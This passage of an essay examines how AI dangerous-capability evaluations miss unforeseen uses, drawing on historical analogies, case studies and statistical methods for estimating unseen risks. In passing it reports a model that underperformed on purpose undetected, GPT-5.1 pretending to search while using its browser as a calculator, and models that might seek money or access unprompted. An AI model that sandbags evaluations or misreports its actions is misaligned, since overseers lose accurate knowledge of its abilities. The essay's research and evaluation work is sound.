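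Outsiders have tried to guess the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the methods the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted removed with the agency's earlier advice. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed his conclusion.

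These discoveries count as a success for evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic abilities before release so that defenders have time to act, and they found the weaknesses using models that the public could not yet use. Their published lists did not name this danger, but their researchers looked for it anyway, so a company may test for dangers that its framework omits.

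The companies' response also suggests that they were not fully prepared. They are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used encryption, and they have moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continues. If the halt covers tests of new models, developers will not be able to run the kind of test that found these weaknesses.

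### What kinds of miss were these?

A case counts as a miss only if something was discovered after the first tests. This excludes the lattice attack, which Anthropic found with unreleased models, and the unpublished weaknesses.

| Model | What the developer or first testers reported | What people found later | Gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Arithmetic without worked steps | Outside researchers got better answers with step-by-step prompts | 9 to 20 months | Under-elicitation |
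| GPT-4 | It might help to identify people | ETH Zurich inferred personal details from ordinary comments | 7 months | Known danger, little tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5% on buffer overflows | Google reached 71%, then 100% | 2 months | Under-elicitation |
| o3 | Refusals to identify people | Users located photographs | 1 day | Known use, no reported test |
| Claude, 2025 | General skill at coding and writing | North Korean workers held jobs they were not qualified for | Unknown | Use not on the list |
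| Claude Mythos Preview | Bugs in cryptographic software | Anthropic found flaws in the algorithms | Probably months | Under-elicitation, no listed threat model |

None of the six is a good example of a purpose that nobody had imagined. Even the job fraud was new only to the people who wrote the lists. The six cases are more like the tank, which Wells had described in a magazine long before the War Office took an interest, than like broadcasting.

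Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluators will probably overlook some threats entirely, because AI models learn so differently from people. In their hypothetical example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological dangers that humans miss. None of the cases since then is a clear real example.

The six cases come from a search for misses, so they cannot show how often misses happen. They do show that evaluations often miss uses because evaluators did not try hard enough at a task they had already thought of.

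### Dangers that were on the lists

Researchers also foresaw some uses. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence (finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them and evading detection) and weapons (such as giving usable instructions for making a biological weapon). A widely read report on the malicious use of AI, by Miles Brundage and others, had already discussed automated hacking in February 2018.

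Models were not yet good at these things. In April 2025 OpenAI could still write that its evaluations had found none of its models capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. The position changed soon afterwards:

- **Biological weapons.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against this kind of misuse, two years after Shevlane and colleagues' list. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared them because it expected its next models to be more likely to reach the threshold. This was a precaution, not proof that the model could help someone build a weapon.
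- **Cyber attack.** OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level, 40 months after the list.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** OpenAI made this a research category in April 2025. About 17 months later, it reported that Astra could do badly on purpose without being detected.

In the first two cases, the warning came early enough for developers to write threat models, build tests and prepare protections before they needed them. The officers who thought of carriers as scouts did not have as good a list of what to look for.

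However, these successes were easier than foreseeing radio broadcasting. Hacking and biological weapons are old dangers, and forecasters only had to ask which known harms a very capable assistant would make easier to cause. Some dangers on the lists may also turn out to be false alarms. Persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking, may be one, though no one has shown that the worry was mistaken.

If developers listed the three dangers above and missed only encryption, they missed one severe danger in four. That share falls to zero if one counts encryption as part of the cybersecurity category. With so few cases, the estimate depends almost entirely on how one classifies a single danger.

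The count also covers only a few years and includes only what people have made public. A criminal or an intelligence agency that finds a new use for a model has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic could find the North Korean workers because they were using Claude on the company's servers. A developer cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

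## How does AI differ from the historical technologies?

The machines in the historical cases did one or two physical things and needed people to operate them. An AI model can attempt almost any task that people do on a computer, and it can work for hours with little supervision. Some of these differences weaken the argument from history, and others strengthen it.

### How quickly do uses spread?

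Electricity took about 40 years to make American factories measurably more productive, according to Rosenberg, or two to three decades, according to MIT Sloan. Rosenberg reports that a quarter of these factories used electric power in 1910 and three quarters did in 1930. Owners were reluctant to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked, so many of the first users were new industries building their first factories. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have years to notice a dangerous use that evaluators missed.

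The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish four stages, and Narayanan illustrates them with programming in a talk of the same name: researchers develop language models, companies build them into code editors, individuals start making simple apps with them, and finally organisations and habits change to suit the technology. Better models do little to speed up the later stages.

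In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology restated the case with the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the model's effects depend on how many people use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

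The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital that wanted an older prediction tool had to buy it, install it and train staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys probably asked different questions, and neither figure shows how often the chatbot's answers changed a patient's treatment.

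The two sides also read the same evidence differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the second figure more informative. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, whereas Lambert's *When will average people feel AI's impact?* still called it "a rounding error in everyday life" in September 2026. Both could be right, because many people can try something without changing how they live.

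For a dangerous use, the first capable user matters more than the typical one. If every organisation has a 4% chance of adopting a technology in any given year, half of them will have adopted it after about 17 years. But if 100 criminal groups each have the same 4% chance, the chance that at least one adopts it in the first year is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. Historical technologies had early adopters too. Aluminium makers, for example, used electricity almost at once because they needed the current itself and did not have to wait for better electric motors.

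In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect time to adapt when a change requires millions of people to work differently, but not when a criminal finds a new use.

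### What AI still has to wait for

The US military's experience suggests that missing complements still delay physical uses of AI, but delay software uses much less. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) draws on interviews and Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer.

According to an American official cited by Steckler, image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of its war with Iran, however, the United States struck about 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, target processing probably no longer limited the number of strikes. Steckler adds that the faster strikes have not brought strategic success or changed how America fights.

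Drones have spread more slowly. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and other parts. Replicator also came with no new doctrine to guide units in using the drones.

With drones, the Army had already made much the same mistake that navies made with early carriers. From 2014 it paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters, mainly to help the pilots see more. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept pairing the two aircraft until 2025. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

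War removes some of these delays. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts.

Steckler chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest kinds of AI for an armed force to adopt, so his evidence probably overstates the delay for AI in general. He expects software-only tools to spread more easily but still to meet institutional resistance. Daniels (2022), in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, judged that AI was unlikely to reshape warfare soon because neither America nor China had developed new ways of fighting or new organisations around it. According to Steckler, that is still largely true four years later, even though the software has improved enormously.

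Hackers can put AI to use with much less delay than developers of robot weapons, because the computers and networks they need are already in place. The historical delays are therefore a better guide to robot weapons than to cyber attacks.

### More uses and more users

Buckingham had to judge an engine for one job, whereas evaluators of a general AI model would have to consider nearly everything people do with text, images or code. Any list of uses they make will therefore probably leave out more.

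More than a billion people now use AI. They far outnumber testers, so they are even more likely to find new uses first than users of earlier technologies were. Most people who stumble on a harmful use will not want to exploit it, and some may report it. But criminals search for criminal uses, so they will make up a larger share of the people who find them than of all users.

AI's many users make it more likely that evaluators will miss a use, but a missed use may also be noticed sooner, at least when the people who find it have no reason to hide it. Within a day of o3's release, people were using it to work out where photographs were taken, whereas naval officers needed years of war games to learn what aircraft carriers could do.

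A little evidence suggests that uses are still harder to predict than abilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, forecast the progress of AI and its social effects in an essay called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor call his forecasts of the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those of its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this. He is only one forecaster, but his results match the contrast Rosenberg drew between making an invention work and knowing what it will be for.

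### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally to testing a model by itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), they argued that most questions about misuse cannot be answered without specifying who is using the model and where.

Phishing is a clear example of misuse that is hard to detect from the request alone. A criminal asks a model for an email that mentions a colleague's urgent deadline and invites the colleague to click on a link. The email itself is harmless, and an honest person might send the same one. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of preventing phishing, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary biology questions.

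They conclude that testers should stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". Testers should instead find out what new things attackers can do with it, so that others can prepare. Most defences would then lie outside the model, as email scanners do. They accept exceptions for outputs such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used.

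Traditional safety engineers also judge a system in its setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with the "upstream" study of what a general model might do in any application. The car's engineers can state the conditions under which their assessment holds, but someone who assesses a general model before release can do so only very loosely.

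Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to put protections in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Cullen and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had said that testing and training models for safety was not useless.

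In cybersecurity, later events support Cullen's position. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the ability of openly released models to find software flaws automatically added little risk. In 2026, Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's defended network on every completed run. Evaluators could see that this was dangerous without knowing who would use Astra. Phishing still fits the original argument, because evaluators learn almost nothing about who will send the emails by testing how well a model writes them.

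A model's abilities depend mostly on the model and its tools, but the harm it causes also depends on the user and the target. This supports the historical argument's premise that evaluators learn little from their tests about uses outside their threat models. It also means their mistakes are not necessarily disastrous, because a good email scanner can block a malicious link even if no one foresaw how a model would help send it.

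### When the model finds the use

In the historical cases, users knew what needed doing, so they found purposes for a technology that its designers had missed. With AI, the model itself may supply some of that knowledge.

Evaluators can ask a model what harm someone could do with it, and its training data covers far more occupations than any engineer has read about. This makes up for part of what engineers don't know about other people's work. But the model may misjudge its own abilities, as Claude did when it first reported finding nothing in AES. It also lacks information about which payments a particular company never checks, though it may get that information after release, when the company connects it to its accounts. It would then have both a designer's general knowledge and a clerk's local knowledge, which were usually held by different people when earlier technologies were introduced.

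A model can also find a use while it is working. In the clearest examples so far, models have found new ways to achieve a purpose that people chose. Astra, for instance, found and used two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's exercise. People often specify the purpose in great detail. In May 2026 Google said its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917, but Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines.

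But the line between means and purposes is blurry. A model working on a long project might decide that it needs money or access to another computer, and try to get it, even though nobody gave it that purpose. Shevlane and colleagues were referring to this sort of creativity when they warned about unknown threat models.

When a person thinks of a new use for a machine, other people usually have to learn it before it has much effect. Reeves could land aircraft quickly only after he had authority over a ship and its crew had practiced for months. An AI model that finds a new use during a task may be able to carry it out immediately. The historical cases can't show how often this will happen, because those technologies couldn't find new uses themselves.

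The argument from history changes when the AI model itself finds and carries out new uses. Evaluators may still miss some, but their lack of users' knowledge no longer fully explains why. Evidence of these uses has to come from watching models pursue open-ended goals, and a model that can underperform on purpose might hide what it finds.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework he shares with Kapoor holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor have replied that many limits lie outside the technology, where better design cannot remove them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still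 held in November that human and organisational change would set the pace. If the AI Futures Project is right, an evaluation could go out of date within months, much as Buckingham's assumption of 250 mph did over two decades.

### The cost of a wrong "no"

Most historical assessors were deciding whether to spend money on a device. If they wrongly rejected it, they lost its benefits, or a rival got them first. An evaluator who wrongly concludes that an AI model isn't dangerous may expose other people to severe harm.

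| Mistake | When funding a device | When releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an important use | The benefits come late, or go to a rival | Someone may cause harm before defenders are ready |
| Expecting a use that never comes | The money is wasted, as with the US Navy's rail gun | Useful work is delayed by needless restrictions |

Let *p* be the chance that a technology has some important use. A funder who cares only about expected value should fund the technology if *p* × benefit is greater than its cost, and an evaluator should restrict a model if *p* × harm is greater than the loss from restricting it.

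Some famous refusals to fund new technologies may have been sound decisions, which would make them weaker evidence of poor foresight. If a successful device would be worth 20 times what it costs to develop, a funder should refuse any project with less than a 5% chance of success. A panel that refused 100 projects with a 4% chance each would make the right decision every time but still turn away about four successes, and writers would later remember those four.

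Suppose that a severe misuse would do 1,000 times as much harm as restricting the model. The evaluator should then restrict it if the chance of misuse is above 0.1%. A 4% chance is low enough to justify the panel's refusals, but it is 40 times the evaluator's threshold. Even if evaluators overlook uses less often than the historical assessors did, their mistakes could matter more.

This reasoning has a limit because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a use that nobody has thought of. An evaluator who restricted every model that might have such a use would restrict every model. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan object that they burden companies that build useful tools instead of the people who misuse them, and can cut the public off from the benefits.

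Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. The United States made up for Langley's long neglect of jets by copying Whittle's engine, but it lost years. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

Funders of devices and developers of AI also have different incentives. A funder gains from discovering another use for a device. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer may prefer not to discover a misuse it cannot prevent, because it would then have to either withhold the model or release it knowing of the misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI looked for weaknesses in encryption and reported them, so developers do not always act on this incentive.

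### Useful surprises and dangerous ones

Evaluators need to know how often people miss severe dangers, but the historical record mostly covers uses of every kind. Rosenberg observes that new benefits of medicines are commonly discovered but get less attention than harmful side effects. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure. To estimate how many severe dangers experts missed, evaluators would need to know what proportion of the missed uses were severely harmful, and no study in the historical record gives that proportion.

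Severe dangers may be easier to foresee than other uses, because evaluators look for them specifically. Researchers listed hacking and biological weapons as dangers well before models were good at either. But people who look for harmful uses can still be slow to find them. Armed forces always want to know how a machine could hurt an enemy, yet their officers took about two decades to work out how to use aircraft carriers. The military cases are weaker evidence about how one person might misuse AI, because those officers were planning for organised war.

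In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI companions and the harm known as "AI psychosis" had taken most observers by surprise. They link AI psychosis to chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. They had warned that chatbots might affect mental health, but they distinguish such a general warning from a prediction of the particular harm. These harms arose when ordinary people talked to a chatbot, and required no criminal intent or expertise. A test for help with weapons or hacking would not have examined such conversations.

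## How much does a clean test result say about untested uses?

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on what the tests could have detected.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that writes a working exploit can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and training the evaluators gave it. Evaluators have no established way to tell whether someone else could get the model to succeed. The clearest evidence for this view is that GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100% in two months.

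A test score is hard to apply outside the test, even as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but the tasks criminals would give it aren't drawn from there. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from documents a user puts in the prompt.

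Barnett and Thiergart also expect evaluators to miss some threats entirely. They call all these limits fundamental, meaning that more thorough testing of the current kind cannot remove them.

A clean test result can't set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, if an upper bound means a proof that the model can't do something. But developers decide whether to release a model on the balance of probabilities, and a model's failure on a test can change those probabilities a lot or hardly at all.

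### What evaluators can rule out

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided they are better than any attacker at finding dangerous abilities. Developers have some advantages over attackers, because they can use versions of a model that don't refuse requests and can train a model specifically for the dangerous task.

OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser and tasks related to creating biological threats, and had it practise hacking on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still did worse than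 OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger version of gpt-oss had not reached High.

This is much better evidence than an ordinary test that a model fails, because an attacker with less skill and computing power would probably do worse using the same methods. It is weaker evidence about attackers who invent better methods later, since they can still use the copies people have downloaded, which OpenAI cannot recall. It also covers only biology and hacking, and evaluators cannot train a model for a use that nobody has thought of.

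For models that people cannot download, the advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret, because anyone who stole them could retrain the model just as the developer can. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government with its own specialists.

Evaluators can also argue that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls an "inability argument". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops one for hacking. That argument follows the usual steps from threat models to proxy tasks to results, so it covers only the attacks that evaluators identified at the start.

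A more general version might also cover unlisted uses. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) noted that most evaluations were far easier than the dangerous acts they were meant to warn of. A model that cannot answer questions about biological weapons, for example, is very unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through making one. He proposed defining a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. Evaluators could then use cheaper tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval.

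Burden's argument about underlying skills implies that this works even for a use nobody has imagined, as long as the use requires a skill the model lacks. But Karnofsky warned that easy tests would stop being reassuring as models improved, and this has happened in hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so nobody can argue that it is too poor a programmer to be dangerous.

### What a clean result does to the odds

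Suppose evaluators believe there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous use. Their tests detect such a use 60% of the time when it exists and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have a dangerous use. The tests catch 120 of these and miss 80. The 800 harmless models also pass, so 80 of the 880 clean results are wrong, or about 9%.

If only half of the dangerous uses are on the evaluators' list, they test for the right use in 100 of the 200 dangerous models and catch 60. The other 140 pass, as do the 800 harmless ones, so about 15% of clean results are wrong. If none of the uses is on the list, the tests catch nothing, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous stays at 20%.

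In general, let *p* be the chance of a dangerous use before testing, *c* the share of dangerous uses on the list, and *d* the chance of detecting a listed one. Then:

Risk left after a clean result = *p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*)

| Share of dangerous uses on the list | Chance of detecting a listed use | Risk left, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 9% |
| Half | 100% | 11% |
| Half | 60% | 15% |
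| None | Any | 20% |

On these figures, perfect tests for half of the uses leave more risk than mediocre tests for all of them. Half of all the dangerous models have an unlisted use, but among the 140 that pass the tests, the share rises to 71% (100 models).

Nobody knows the true value of *c*. The mechanics and students barely noticed when branches were missing from a fault tree, which suggests that evaluators will tend to overestimate *c* and so be too reassured by a clean result.

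The 20% in the last row is based on the assumption that the tests provide no information about the skills an unlisted use would need. Suppose instead that the tests reliably show that the model is bad at programming, and that four fifths of the unlisted dangerous uses require good programming. That rules out 160 of the 200 dangerous models, leaving 40 among the remaining 840, a risk of about 5%. By the same reasoning, evaluators who find that a model is an excellent programmer should raise their estimate of the risk from uses they haven't listed.

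### No failures in 3,000 trials

A test can be far too small even for a listed danger. Suppose evaluators try 3,000 times to get a dangerous answer and never succeed. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*.

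If users then make 100 million attempts, a 0.1% rate would produce 100,000 dangerous answers. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. Evaluators would need about 300 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one dangerous answer in 100 million attempts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a single trial can miss. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round refusals. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to about 18%.

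Drawing so many answers takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer to correct for the change. For example, suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. This let them estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers.

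The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to make the target model more likely to comply. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance with the most effective rewording. Thousands of clean trials with one wording may therefore reveal little about how a model will respond to another.

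### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave when users sent far more requests than evaluators had tested. Most of them worked at Anthropic. They had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each request, they measured the probability that a Claude model would give a particular harmful answer, even if it nearly always refused. They then took a small sample of requests and used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

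The forecast relies on a regular pattern in how success rates rise as more requests are tried. Suppose the most successful of 100 requests works once in 10⁸ attempts, and the most successful of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved with ten times as many requests. If the pattern continues, the most successful of 10,000 will work once in 10² attempts, and the most successful of 100,000 once in 10¹. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests would have seen almost nothing but refusals.

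"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 requests to forecast how often the most effective of 90,000 would draw out a dangerous answer, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes tested, its method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Underestimates give developers false confidence. In a smaller and more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used complete answers, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

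Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, though they acknowledged that attackers adapt and that people may use models in new settings. They also had to specify the harmful answer before they could measure its probability. Their method can therefore show that a specified danger is more likely than a small test suggests, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody specified.

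It is still difficult to obtain examples of rare behaviour to study. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing them, using a billion responses from a small model as a reference. No method was accurate while using little compute. Altering a model's internal workings, as Angell and colleagues did, used little compute but often produced examples unlike the model's own. Training the model on genuine examples eventually did better, but it took about a million runs of the model just to match the low-compute methods.

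### Counting kinds that nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate, another statistical method, comes closer to the problem of unlisted uses. It uses what people have found so far to predict how often they will find something of a new kind. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

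Suppose testers report 200 problems with a model and sort them into kinds. Eighteen kinds contain only one problem each. The estimate is 18/200, so about 9% of further findings should be of new kinds.

A finding picked at random from the 200 has an 18 in 200 chance of being unlike any of the other 199, so that it would have looked new if it had been made last. The next finding is in almost the same position, which is why its chance of being a new kind is about 9%. That chance will fall as testers discover more kinds, and because the estimate is based on only 18 cases, luck could easily shift it by a few percentage points. The estimate also doesn't show what the new kinds will be or how much harm they could do.

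The estimate assumes that later users will search the same way the testers did. Suppose the 200 findings came from security experts, but accountants make one in ten of the later findings. If half of the accountants' findings are of new kinds, the share of new kinds among all later findings would be 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 13%.

Testers who search very narrowly can even get an estimate of zero for the chance of finding something new. If British Post Office engineers in the early 1930s had recorded aircraft interfering with their signals 200 times, and nothing else, the estimate would have been zero because no kind of finding appeared just once. That would have been roughly right for their own future logbooks, but it would not have predicted what the Air Ministry would do with the same effect.

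Sorting the findings also takes some judgement. If testers count fraud by email and fraud by telephone as separate kinds, more kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will rise.

### How many theorems does a model know?

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the estimate to work out how much knowledge language models have that has not yet appeared in their answers. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases and merged different names for the same theorem. They then used the numbers of theorems that appeared once, twice and so on to estimate how many more would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

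OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems, while its newer GPT-4o named only 702. But more of GPT-4o's theorems came up only rarely, which suggested that it could name more that hadn't yet appeared. The estimated total, including theorems not yet named, was higher for GPT-4o (1,189) than for GPT-3.5 (1,064). Across the nine models, the theorems already named made up 19% to 84% of the estimated total.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but these checks covered at most three times as many answers as the method had seen, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. The totals also depended on the wording of the instructions, since clearer instructions brought out more theorems.

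The method suits theorems because people can look them up by name and count them. Li and colleagues doubted that it would extend easily to proof techniques, which are hard to identify automatically and often occur together. Harmful uses would be at least as hard to count, because there is no database to check them against.

### Choosing the requests

All these estimates depend on which requests evaluators send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models wrote far too much or got stuck repeating themselves. They generated prompts at random from a second model's vocabulary, then concentrated on those that produced increasingly extreme behaviour, tracking how rare each level was. The estimated probabilities changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. They warn that their figures are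 useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

One improvement is to test models on real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model answer instead. They then searched the new answers for misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody had listed. The search would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 was "calculator hacking", which means using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

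They also put a limit on how common any undiscovered kind of misbehaviour could be. After GPT-5.4's release, they checked about 700,000 of its responses to real users and found no new kind. Their reasoning was as follows:

1. They assumed that their search would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times.
2. A kind that occurred in 0.00286% of responses, or one in 35,000, would appear about 20 times on average. The chance that it appeared fewer than ten times is about 0.5%.
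3. They allowed for as many as ten unknown kinds, so the chance of missing any that were at least this common is no more than 5%.

Unlike the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, this limit covers misbehaviour that nobody had named in advance. Its weakest point is the assumption that the search would recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, since calculator hacking is the only new kind it is known to find, and that was fairly common. Even if the assumption holds, 100 million responses could include nearly 3,000 cases of an undiscovered kind. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

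The rates of known misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues predicted were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. But calculator hacking was 21 times more common in GPT-5.4 than they had predicted, mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use.

A more serious problem for unforeseen uses is that the tests were designed to detect a model that misbehaves, for example by deceiving its user or producing banned content. A model can behave well while it helps someone do harm. When Claude helped North Korean workers write code for their employers, each answer could have looked like ordinary, competent help.

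Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will ask of a much more capable model. People had little reason to keep asking an earlier model for things it could not do, and they could not ask for help with purposes they had not yet thought of. Williams and colleagues concede that better sampling of old requests will not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that those requests don't bring out.

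## How can evaluators find uses that nobody has listed?

Past conversations are not enough to reveal unlisted uses, so evaluators need other ways to identify candidates, both before and after a model's release. Most of the available methods come from outside AI, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

Suppose evaluators learn that a new model is far better at mathematics than the last one, but none of their threat models includes mathematics. They need to work out that the model could be used to break encryption. Ciphers and digital signatures are secure only while certain mathematical problems take too long to solve, so a model that finds shortcuts may undermine them, as Claude did with the signature scheme HAWK.

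This is an easy case, and we know the answer in advance. Cryptographers have relied on mathematics for decades, so almost any mathematician could have suggested cryptography. A method that would not have led evaluators to it is probably poor, but passing this test does not mean a method would lead them to more obscure uses.

### Describing the ability without its purpose

In *Innovation Relies on the Obscure* (2012), the psychologist Tony McCaffrey tested a remedy for functional fixedness, the effect Duncker showed with his candles and boxes. Someone using McCaffrey's generic-parts technique breaks an object into parts and asks whether each part can be divided further and whether their description of it implies a use. If the description implies a use, they replace it with a description based only on material and shape.

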